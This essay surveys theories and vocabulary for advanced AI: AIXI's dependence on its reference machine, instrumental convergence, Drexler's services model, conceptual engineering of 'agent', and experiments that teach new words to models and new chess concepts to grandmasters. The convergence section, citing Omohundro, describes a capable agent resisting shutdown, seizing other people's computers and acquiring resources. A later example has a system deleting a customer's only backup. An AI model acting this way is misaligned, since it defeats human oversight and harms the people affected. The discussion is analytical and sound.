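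For example, suppose AIXI considers only two hypotheses, one that takes 3 bits to describe and another that takes 5. It starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the first. Pulling a lever gives a reward of 0.5 under either hypothesis, while pressing a button gives a reward of 1 if the second is true and nothing otherwise. The button's expected reward is only 0.2, so AIXI pulls the lever. If it then observes something eight times as probable under the second hypothesis, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the second. The button's expected reward rises to about 0.67, so AIXI presses it.

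AIXI is optimal only on average. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised program may beat it on a particular set of tasks, but no agent does better across all computable tasks when they are weighted this way. They also say that AIXI explores automatically, because useful information leads to higher rewards later. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, had shown that this exploration can fail badly.

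The problem is that a program's length depends on the computer that runs it, which the theory calls the *reference machine*. This is often harmless, because any general-purpose machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes program lengths by at most a constant. For a system that only makes predictions, a switch adds at most a fixed number of errors, but Leike and Hutter proved that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

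For any computable rule of behaviour, however poor, "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a reference machine that favours a hypothesis under which departing from the rule is disastrous. The world behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. AIXI could find out that this hypothesis is false only by departing from the rule. If the machine gives the hypothesis a probability of about 99 per cent, AIXI values departing at less than 0.01, even if departing would really earn the maximum reward of 1. AIXI will therefore follow the rule for as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 that way. If the rule guesses binary digits and gets only every third one right, AIXI does worse than someone tossing a coin.

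The constant can be so small that programs for the ordinary reference machine need at most seven extra bits to run on another machine, yet an AIXI built on that other machine can score close to the lowest possible value when measured with the ordinary one. Measured with some machines, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent behaviour. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory" of intelligence. Physicists can convert a description of motion from one frame of reference to another, but no comparable rule reconciles two reference machines that rank the same agents in opposite orders.

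The objection that these machines are contrived, and that a natural one would behave differently, needs a definition of "natural", and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Requiring short translations to and from a trusted machine would still leave us to choose which machine to trust.

Another remedy, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends, is to make the agent explore more than AIXI would. This can remove the dependence on the machine in the long run, but in one version that Leike and Hutter discuss, the agent has to try actions that it considers likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the long-run standard by entering a trap it can't escape and then acting as well as possible inside it.

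### Bounds from above, trends from below

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), to which Legg and Hutter both contributed, puts this theory to practical use. In it, Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence partly by extending current trends. If the computing cost of a given AI task keeps falling fourfold a year, a task that costs a billion dollars today will cost about 15,000 dollars in eight years. They warn that superintelligence may turn out very different from such extrapolations, so they also use AIXI as an upper bound. No real system can have a higher Legg-Hutter score than AIXI, and on average no predictor can make fewer mistakes with the same data.

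They treat intelligence as a continuum that ends at AIXI, but they define where superintelligence begins by comparison with humans. A superintelligence should at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do it perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only technology available in 2010, since otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem.

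AIXI is impossible to build, because no program can calculate *K*(μ) for every task, but it can still be useful as an upper bound. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine either. The comparison somewhat overstates the theory's usefulness. Engineers can use thermodynamics to calculate that an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvins can turn at most half of its heat into work, but nobody can calculate AIXI's score or the exact score of a real AI system. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the formula into a practical test, but an approximate score doesn't show how far a system is from the limit.

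Some limits are more definite and don't depend on the reference machine. Genewein and colleagues list limits from physics, logic and the theory of computation, along with the time needed to build things and the imprecision of measurements. For example, no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second, however intelligent its software.

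But such limits rule out few of the outcomes that people disagree about. Present chips use far more energy than this minimum, so the limit fits almost any forecast for the next few decades. Genewein and colleagues concede that their list does not easily show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of the eighteenth century. A high average score doesn't settle such questions either, because a system can improve on average and remain poor at particular tasks.

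AIXI also can't represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of its environment, because it considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of their world and share it with others. The original version is an awkward model for a machine that someone might unplug, which is the situation the next argument is about.

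### Different goals, same intermediate aims

In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that even a robot built to play chess could be dangerous. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one would try to stop anyone from doing that. It might also break into other people's computers, because more computing power would let it play better. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

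Bostrom (2012) makes two claims about intelligence and goals in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals, so a highly intelligent agent could care only about calculating the digits of pi. The second, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that agents with very different final goals will often have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. Bostrom discusses five such intermediate goals and gives exceptions to each.

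| Intermediate aim | Why it helps with many goals | When the reason is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal. | The goal is about the near future, or a copy could take over. |
| Keeping the same final goal | A later version with another goal would work for something else. | Others will cooperate only if the goal changes. |
| Better thinking | Better decisions make success more likely. | The agent can rely on expert advice. |
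| Better technology | The same inputs produce more. | Developing it costs more than it saves. |
| More resources | Most goals can use energy and matter. | Rivals have already taken what is within reach. |

Bostrom thinks we can predict that a superintelligence would pursue such aims, but not what it would do to achieve them. Similarly, we could expect Deep Blue to win without predicting its moves, but for that we had to know its final goal. He also suggests using goals to identify minds where the concept of a person fails. If software minds could swap memories and merge, as Vinge expected, it might be best to tell them apart by their final values instead of by their bodies or memories.

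The argument applies only to an agent that chooses actions for their expected effect on a fairly stable goal, and Omohundro tries to show that advanced systems will become like this. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and a rival could charge for every trip. Omohundro thinks agents with such inconsistencies do worse in competition, and that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove even those that nobody had exploited yet. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker, and it saves the effort of correcting them.

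Another question is how wide the "wide range" of goals is. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to examine agents whose desires are selected at random. A simple case shows why such agents might tend to make similar choices. Suppose an agent is equally likely to prefer any of three outcomes. One door leads to the first outcome, and another leads to a choice between the other two. The agent will take the second door two times out of three, even though it doesn't desire options for their own sake.

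That result depends on how we count outcomes. If we split the outcome behind the first door into two, with a choice between them, the bias would disappear. How we count outcomes depends on our concepts, so even this very abstract argument partly relies on them. The case for resources depends less on the counting, because nearly every kind of physical project uses energy and matter.

### One agent or many services

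In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that this way of thinking may be wrong to start from the rational agent. Economists developed the rational agent as an idealised model of a human decision-maker, and AI theorists then applied that model to machines. Drexler prefers to describe AI by the services it provides, such as translation or engineering design. One of those services could be developing new services. Together, they might eventually do everything that people want from a superintelligence, without any single system that pursues a goal of its own.

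Drexler accepts that people will build agents. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk on the same ideas, he calls them "useful products of diverse kinds" but does not treat them as central. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI research, reports that he is still shifting the discussion from single systems to an ecology of systems and the institutions needed to direct it.

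Drexler also uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If intelligence can be combined with any goal, it can be combined with the goal of translating one page within a minute on one computer. A system with that goal has no use for vast resources. Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep using resources to check its count if checking carried no penalty. The obvious remedy is to penalize the use of time and resources, which is normal in engineering. It is unclear whether designers will do this reliably, but the idea of a superintelligence with limited goals is at least coherent.

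A group of services also need not behave like one agent with a goal, even if every service in it is rational. Suppose three services vote on where to put a data centre. The first ranks Memphis above New York and New York above Chicago, the second ranks New York above Chicago and Chicago above Memphis, and the third ranks Chicago above Memphis and Memphis above New York. Each service's preferences are consistent, but majorities prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, so the group has the same circular preferences as Omohundro's driver.

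Omohundro could reply that a group like this would lose out to groups that settle their conflicts, so competition would make the survivors more like agents. Genewein and colleagues describe one way this might happen, in which many AI systems could form a fully automated company with aims distinct from those of its members. If the members were copies of one model and communicated very quickly, central planning might work better for them than for a human company. Other critics of Drexler reply that somebody will want a general agent anyway, because a machine that can earn money without supervision is valuable to its owner. Language models, which surprised both sides, have not settled this, since one model can provide many separate services and also act as an agent.

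Drexler's model would change what we should expect of general agents even if they do appear. He thinks they would probably emerge in a world that already had superintelligent services, so other people could resist them with comparable abilities. Bostrom's prediction of unlimited expansion is about an agent without serious rivals, and he admits that other powerful agents would complicate it in ways that nobody fully understands.

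Experiments can help determine which description fits a particular collection of AI systems. An engineer could remove one of the services and watch what the others do. If they arrange a replacement and continue towards the same result, even though nobody programmed them to, it makes sense to treat the collection as an agent with a goal. If the work stops until a person repairs the collection, treating it as separate services will predict its behaviour better.

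## The view that new concepts have to be made

Legg, Hutter and Bostrom hope to describe any advanced mind with a few very general concepts that already exist. Other researchers think people also need words for what particular systems do, and that many of those words don't exist yet. One case that persuaded them came in 2022, when Google put an engineer, Blake Lemoine, on leave. He had published his conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot, and declared it a conscious person. In *The Model Is The Message* (2022), the philosopher Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who had evaluated Lemoine's claims, rejected his conclusion but thought the affair showed that "reality has outpaced the available language".

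LaMDA had adjusted its answers to what Lemoine seemed to expect, which requires some kind of model of the user. "Sentient" is a poor word for that ability, and so is "scripted", because nobody had written the answers in advance. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas wanted to separate intelligence, sentience and consciousness, so that a system could have one without the others, and they coined names for seven problems. Their "Ouroboros Language Problem", named after the snake that eats its own tail, arises when developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote. Researchers later needed a name for the resulting loss of quality, but they settled on "model collapse" instead.

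### Improving a concept or keeping it working

Conceptual engineering means deliberately introducing, revising or removing concepts. Philosophers usually think of it as a way to improve concepts. Kevin Scharp, for example, has proposed a replacement for the concept of truth that avoids the paradoxes the existing concept leads to, and Sally Haslanger has proposed new concepts for the words "woman" and "man" to help the fight for gender equality. Both philosophers made their proposals because they thought the existing concept was already defective, not because of a new machine.

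Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, argue that new technology usually calls instead for what they call *adaptation*. When a new machine disrupts a concept that had worked well enough, people change their concepts so that they can keep serving the same purpose. "Brain death", for example, removed the uncertainty that ventilators had caused, but it did not obviously make doctors' concepts better than they were before ventilators.

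Improving a concept requires showing that it was confused or unjust all along, while adapting one requires knowing what it was for and checking whether it still works. Sometimes the best adaptation is to leave the concept unchanged and not apply it to the new case.

The word "agent" is a good test case. In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and warned of "digital minds" that nobody could reliably control. A group of AI ethicists replied that this language "misattributes agency" and that accountability belongs with the builders. Hopster and Löhr treat the reply as a complaint about conceptual misalignment. If people call a language model an agent, they may blame the model instead of its developers.

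Suppose a company tells an AI system to cut its storage costs, and the system deletes a customer's only backup. Everyone agrees on what happened, but saying "an agent deleted it" can lead people to ask whether the agent is to blame. They could address this by introducing a new concept, or by revising or removing an existing one.

Introducing a concept takes a definition, a word, and other people who are willing to use it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, offer "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy but whose designers and users set its objectives and limits. The term fits the storage system, so a speaker can admit that the system chose which files to delete and still expect the company to pay for them. But if a later system started to set its own objectives, it would no longer be an agentic tool, and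 people would need another word.

*Revising* the concept means changing what follows from it. AI researchers have already done this for their own purposes. A standard textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. Even a thermostat qualifies, and calling it an agent doesn't imply that it can be blamed. For everyone to use the word this way without misplacing blame, people would have to change "responsible" too, perhaps by spelling out that a responsible agent must also be able to respond to reasons. That is a lot to ask of the public. People evidently still connect agency with responsibility, since Freire and colleagues cite a study by Petersen and Almor which found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affects how people divide responsibility between the system and its makers.

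*Removing* the concept means describing the event without it, for example by saying that the company told its software to cut costs and the software deleted the backup. This keeps attention on the company, but it leaves out descriptions like "it is trying to save storage", which help an engineer guess which files are at risk next. The word "agent" helps people predict what software will do but is poorly suited to assigning blame, and none of the three operations changes that. People may do best to use the word in engineering and leave it out of contracts.

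Adapting a concept also assumes that its original function is still worth serving. Hopster and Löhr accept that technology changes what people want from their concepts as well as how well the concepts work. We hold people responsible partly so that they will behave better next time. If developers could reliably retrain a system after every mistake, they could improve its behaviour without blaming anything, and it would be less clear which parts of the concept "responsible" are worth preserving.

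### Dropping "artificial intelligence"

The most ambitious term to remove would be "artificial intelligence" itself. STOA (2021), the European Parliament's panel on science and technology, points out that the term describes how we judge a system's performance, not what the system does or how. It can therefore cover almost anything, real or imagined, from thermostats to "terminators". It can also make disagreements look larger than they are. Two people who agree about using AI for cancer screening and for police face recognition may still argue over whether AI is good, if each has a different use in mind.

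The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes the stronger claim that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. In Bender's account, it was a marketing term from the start, used to group work on programming languages, neural networks and much else, and to set that work apart from the rival field of cybernetics. Today it covers protein-structure prediction, translation, face matching, recommendation systems and chatbots. She argues that these are separate, purpose-built systems, and that a single name creates the illusion of one thing that can learn to do all these tasks.

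Bender therefore gives no definition and instead describes what people do with the idea. She accepts that it names a research field and an approach to cognitive science. She also thinks it works as a parlour trick, an ideology, and a way to hide human labour, shift accountability and centralise power. In September 2025, for example, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders. Bender replies that if these decisions are mechanical, ordinary automation is enough, and if they need judgement, elected officials are avoiding their duty. Describing Diella as software that ranks bids makes the argument easier to see.

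Her claim that the systems are all separate is out of date. Face matching and protein prediction still mostly have their own specialised systems, but one current general-purpose model can translate, describe photographs, write programs and play chess, and nobody built it for any one of these tasks. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas had already pointed to Gato, a DeepMind model that could apply what it learned from written instructions to a robot's movements. Part of what people call AI has become more like a single thing since 2022, and anyone who dropped the old term would need a new one to describe that change.

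Incoherence is also a limited objection to a term, because an incoherent term can still be useful. "Medicine" covers vaccines, surgery and talking therapies, which share a purpose but no mechanism, and the word causes no problems. "AI" works well enough as the name of a university department. It works much less well in a statute or a purchasing rule, where somebody has to decide which systems count, and a narrower name is nearly always available for those uses.

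### Borrowing words from people

Most people describe AI with words borrowed from human life rather than coining new words or giving up the old ones, and the philosophical question is how far the borrowed words can apply. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he had meant to give advice about the word "belief", not to say that such systems can never have beliefs, as some readers thought. He thinks the word was originally at home in situations such as one where someone wonders whether a pot is full, goes to look, and then changes what they say.

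He arranges systems by how close they come to that scene. A bare language model, which only assigns probabilities to the next word, is far from it. A chatbot is a little closer because it does something. Next come systems that take in images, then those that can fetch web pages or run code, and then those that control robots. The need for caution lessens at each step. Even for a simple chatbot, he accepts loose talk such as "it thinks you wrote a paper", and in other work he treats a chatbot's conversation as role play.

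Many systems now in use examine pictures, run programs and revise their answers based on the results, so by Shanahan's standard "believes" needs fewer caveats than it did in 2024. His scale helps people judge when they can use such words less cautiously, but it measures only one way in which a system can differ from humans. The same model can hold thousands of conversations at once and generate a claim in one and its denial in another, and giving the model a camera would not settle which of these is its belief.

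Metaphors stretch the meanings of words further. *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (Mitchell, 2024) begins with the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who compared the arrival of large language models to the sudden appearance of a space alien that could talk to us. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects 55 such comparisons in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023). He groups them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or its side effects. Each comparison directs attention to some features of AI and away from others.

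| Metaphor | What it brings out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Safety rules and faults that harm consumers | Risks during development, and harms to fundamental rights |
| Black box | How hard the system is to explain | The human decisions and values behind it |
| Mirror of humanity | Biases that come from society | Biases that come from the technology |
| Library | Dependence on what people have written | The model's ability to transform that material |

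Metaphors affect opinions about policy, though perhaps less than people fear. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law and order, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those in public health, though most of them still preferred law and order. Metaphors may have more influence over research programmes. Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the comparison between people and machines, and the dominant Soviet view came to be that computers were tools to think with. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. The United States, by contrast, spent a billion dollars between 1983 and 1993 on a programme to build "machines that think".

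Several researchers want plainer language. According to Freire and colleagues, Mitchell revives an old warning about "wishful mnemonics", which is that a programmer who names a routine UNDERSTAND may come to feel that it understands. Others would replace "reasoning" with "intermediate computations". *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) mentions work by Inie, Zukerman and Bender that sorts humanlike wording about AI into eight kinds and advises writers on how to avoid each. But plain wording can be uninformative. "Intermediate computations" applies to both a correct proof and a page of nonsense, so it doesn't help a user judge when to rely on the result. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) warns that a metaphor can lead people to trust a system too much or to use it too little.

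Even a misleading metaphor for AI is useful evidence about the person who chose it. *From tools to thieves* (2025) uses metaphors to measure public opinion because people often struggle to state their views of AI directly. Metaphors are much weaker evidence about AI itself. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) sensibly accepts them as aids to intuition but rejects any argument that AI will certainly have some effect because it is just like something else.

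### Words for concepts that people and machines do not share

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) of Google DeepMind think that borrowed words hide differences in how people and machines divide up the world. They assume that each has some concepts the other lacks, and they expect even concepts that seem to match to differ on close inspection. In 2017, for instance, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would have given it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

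"We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" concludes that understanding AI is partly a problem of communication, and that humans and machines both need *neologisms*, new words for concepts that existing words do not express concisely. A good word is neither too detailed nor too vague. "Thing" is too general to be informative, and nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table. The concept must also be just beyond what the learner already knows, like the chess ideas that grandmasters have learned from the program AlphaZero.

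Hewitt and colleagues answer four opposing views. One is that the gap will close by itself as models grow, because models have already become much better at human tasks. They reply that a meaningless change to a prompt can still alter a model's answer drastically, and that machines with superhuman skills will probably differ from us even more. The second point is stronger, since developers may learn to fix erratic behaviour, but a machine that surpasses people at something must be doing something they can't.

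Other opponents want a complete map of the circuits inside a model, or think that the ideal explanation would involve no abstraction. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such maps can keep up with larger models. They add that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but still do not really understand it. Everyone also has to choose some level of abstraction, since nobody would try to explain a program atom by atom.

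The remaining view is that we already have all the words we need, because a longer description can always replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this. They accept that existing language may be able to describe any concept, but object that the description could be long and awkward. Without the word "house", we would have to define a house every time we mentioned one, and we could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". That is a good reason to coin words, but it does not support their title, "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary". If a long description is enough, we can understand AI using our existing vocabulary, though more slowly. Kuhn would have supported the title better, because he thought that people can learn some concepts that they cannot translate at any length.

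### Teaching a model one new word

The same paper includes small experiments with Gemma, a family of open models from Google. In one, the researchers asked Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. A random guesser has a 69 per cent chance of getting it right within ten tries. Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after a hundred tries its chance was only about 20 per cent. A new word that meant roughly "give me a different answer" made its guesses much more varied.

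Another experiment went in the opposite direction, from machine to human. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word on the difference between high- and low-scoring ones. When they requested a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote an enthusiastic one, but when they requested one that was extremely not good, it refused on safety grounds. This suggests that Gemma rates refusals low, though the difference in its scores was modest (3.8 against 3.2 out of 5).

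*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, October 2025) reports a more thorough test of the method. A language model stores each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers added one new word to the vocabulary of a small Gemma model and initially gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate". To each of 700 questions, they added a request that used the new word to ask for an answer with a particular quality. They paired each question with one answer that had that quality and an ordinary answer that lacked it. Training then adjusted only the new embedding to make answers with that quality more probable. Because the rest of the model stayed fixed, it behaved exactly as before whenever the new word was absent.

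The researchers tested seven simple concepts on a hundred other questions. They measured success as the share of the gap that the new word closed between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples:

(score with the new word − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score).

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 787 words, and the short training examples averaged 90. The new word for "short" closed 105 per cent of that gap, bringing the average down to about 55 words.

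They also asked Gemma what each new word meant. They requested synonyms, gave the model a twelve-item questionnaire, and had a larger Google model, Gemini, summarise the replies as an instruction. A model's account of itself may be invented, so they checked it with a *plug-in test*. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way.

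| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The model's ability to describe a word it had met only in examples is impressive, but the results count against the view that new words are necessary. The descriptions did almost as well as the words, and slightly better on average if we exclude the concept of using "like" often (92 per cent against 90). Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even the 32 per cent for "like" may reflect Gemini detecting the word's frequent use in Gemma's replies, rather than Gemma's own account of the concept. All seven concepts also had English names from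 the beginning. The researchers had produced the training answers by asking a stronger model, in English, for flattery, refusals and so on.

The same goes for five more complex concepts from AxBench, a collection of tests for steering models. One was a tendency to include words about islands. The new word for it scored 1.89 on a scale from 0 to 2. The training answers, which a model had written by following an English description of the concept, scored 1.92.

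Some of Gemma's synonyms were stranger. It listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that the researchers had trained to mean single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median for a version of Gemini from 37 to 4, although neither model had been trained to use "lack" this way. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because they look unrelated to a human reader but have similar effects on machines. Another of Gemma's suggestions, "record", made no difference, so the effect is not just a reaction to any odd request. But "lack" may be less strange than it seems. An English speaker asked for "a lack answer" might well leave most things out. "Unrivaled", which closed a quarter of the gap for flattery, also makes some sense, as a word that flatterers use.

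One experiment supports using new words. The researchers trained three new words together, one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers in them, and one for answers that Gemini would find more probable than Gemma's usual ones. The third concept is easy to define, but the definition doesn't tell anyone how to write such an answer. Gemma succeeded 28 per cent of the time when given five examples in the prompt, and 67 per cent of the time when given the new word. For short answers, the examples worked better than the word (92 per cent against 74). So a new word seems most useful for a quality that people can recognise or measure but can't give instructions for.

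### What a new word can cost

Gemma can act on the new word for "answers that Gemini would find probable", but a person who types it learns nothing about what makes those answers probable. Control without understanding may be enough for an engineer, but it is risky if people mistake it for insight, as Molière's doctor did when he explained that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". New terms for human behaviour carry the same risk. Freire and colleagues propose "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Researchers already had "the ELIZA effect", named after a 1966 chatbot, for the tendency to read more understanding into a program than it has. It is hard to think of a chatbot user who would show one and not the other, so the new term adds an analogy but little explanation.

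New concepts also serve people's interests. Hopster and Löhr discuss whether a person and a robot could love each other. If loving behaviour is enough for love, the answer could be yes, and companies that sell companion robots would benefit. If love requires emotions and intentions, the robots are a poor substitute. Critics of the industry choose their words just as carefully, using terms that imply an argument, such as "stochastic parrot" and "fauxtomation" (automation that secretly relies on human workers). A word may be accurate even when someone gains from it, but the gain is a reason to ask what evidence would make its users give it up.

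Competing new terms can split a debate. Many researchers dislike "hallucination" for a model's false statements because it suggests a disturbed perception. Freire and colleagues list three replacements, "mirage", "confabulation" and "bullshit". "Mirage" suggests that the user misperceives something, "confabulation" suggests a faulty memory, and "bullshit", in the philosophical sense, is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Readers now have four terms to search for instead of one. The three replacements could also lead researchers to look for different causes, which would be an advantage if anyone tested those explanations against each other.

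Early definitions are especially hard to undo once they are in a law. Maas gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union later developed a system that could send them through space without technically putting them in orbit. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas warn of a similar mistake in thinking about AI, which they call "premature ontologization". It means assuming that what a technology does now defines what it is. New words can encourage this mistake as easily as old ones.

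People can reduce that danger by naming a thing before they decide what follows from the name. Doctors could use the term *coma dépassé* for patients on ventilators without declaring them dead, which the Harvard committee proposed only nine years later. A word for a new kind of AI system could likewise begin as shorthand for a description, and leave open for a while whether the system is an agent, who is responsible for it, and what anyone owes it.

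## Whether people can learn a machine's concepts

A word for a machine's concept is of limited use to people who cannot learn the concept. Philosophers debated whether some concepts are beyond human reach long before any machine could supply an example. There is now some evidence, including an attempt to teach a machine's concepts to chess grandmasters and a proof from 2026 that nobody yet understands.

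### Closed minds and universal ones

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. Maxwell's equations would still be true, but these people could never understand them. Nagel thinks other truths may be beyond us in the same way, since nothing guarantees that human minds can grasp everything that exists.

Colin McGinn turned this idea into a definition in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys are closed to the theory of electrons, but people are not. McGinn suggests that people are closed to the theory that explains consciousness. We form concepts of consciousness by introspection and concepts of the brain by perception. He thinks neither can give us a concept of whatever links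 the two, though a different kind of mind might find the link quite simple.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks there is no limit to what people can understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he starts from the fact that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. He thinks people are universal in a similar way, in that a mind that can create explanations can understand any explanation. If he is right, a superintelligence could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by using computers.

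The argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. Suppose someone with a pencil and unlimited paper carries out a superintelligence's program by hand. Universality guarantees that they can get the same answers as the machine, but they may have no idea what the answers mean. John Searle made this point in 1980 with a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding a word.

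Deutsch needs people to be able to acquire the concept themselves, not just simulate a mind that has it. That is a claim about how people learn, and the theory of computation does not establish it. Deutsch could reply that understanding is itself a computation, so whatever runs the right program understands. Even then, the program might understand while the person running it with a pencil does not, just as installing a chess program on a laptop does not make the laptop's spreadsheet program any better at chess.

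Time and memory also limit which concepts people can learn in practice. If a language model performs a trillion arithmetic steps to produce one word, a person doing one step per second would need about 32,000 years to produce the same word. No one could learn a concept that takes longer than a human lifetime to learn, even if it is learnable in principle.

McGinn's argument has a gap too, because people can add to their ways of forming concepts. Carey's pupils learned density from drawings of dots in boxes, and neither introspection nor perception alone would have given them the concept. We can't tell from either philosopher's argument how hard a particular concept would be to learn. To find out, someone has to take a concept from a machine that outperforms people and try to teach it to them.

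### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and then teach them to some of the world's best players. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing a human game.

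They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal state, meaning a list of weights for its units. AlphaZero explores many continuations before it moves. The researchers took one it preferred and one it rejected, and looked for weights that gave the preferred one a higher score at every step. For instance, if one unit's values are 3, 4 and 6 along the preferred continuation and 2, 2 and 1 along the rejected one, a weight on that unit alone is enough. They favoured solutions with as few weights as possible, to keep irrelevant information out of the concept.

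Researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, using positions where two versions of it disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 0.61 points per game against the weaker. There was also some evidence that AlphaZero had learned concepts that would be new to people. In one late layer of the network, positions from its own games varied along 8,269 independent directions, while positions from grandmasters' games varied along 7,857.

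Most of the candidates were useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter kept only *teachable* concepts. For each concept, the researchers took an early snapshot of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions where the concept mattered. They trained the snapshot on some of these positions and tested it on others. They counted the concept as teachable if the snapshot improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

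The second filter kept only new concepts. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every thousand candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

"New" has a narrow meaning here. The researchers passed both sets of games through AlphaZero's network, so they compared AlphaZero's representations of the two sets of positions. An idea that grandmasters know well but seldom get to play could therefore count as new.

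Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world title, then studied three or four concepts each. They first tried four puzzles per concept. Next they saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
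|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Across the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too low, because results this varied imply one of at least 0.3. Even if the teaching had no effect, eight or more of the ten changes would go in the same direction about 11 per cent of the time.

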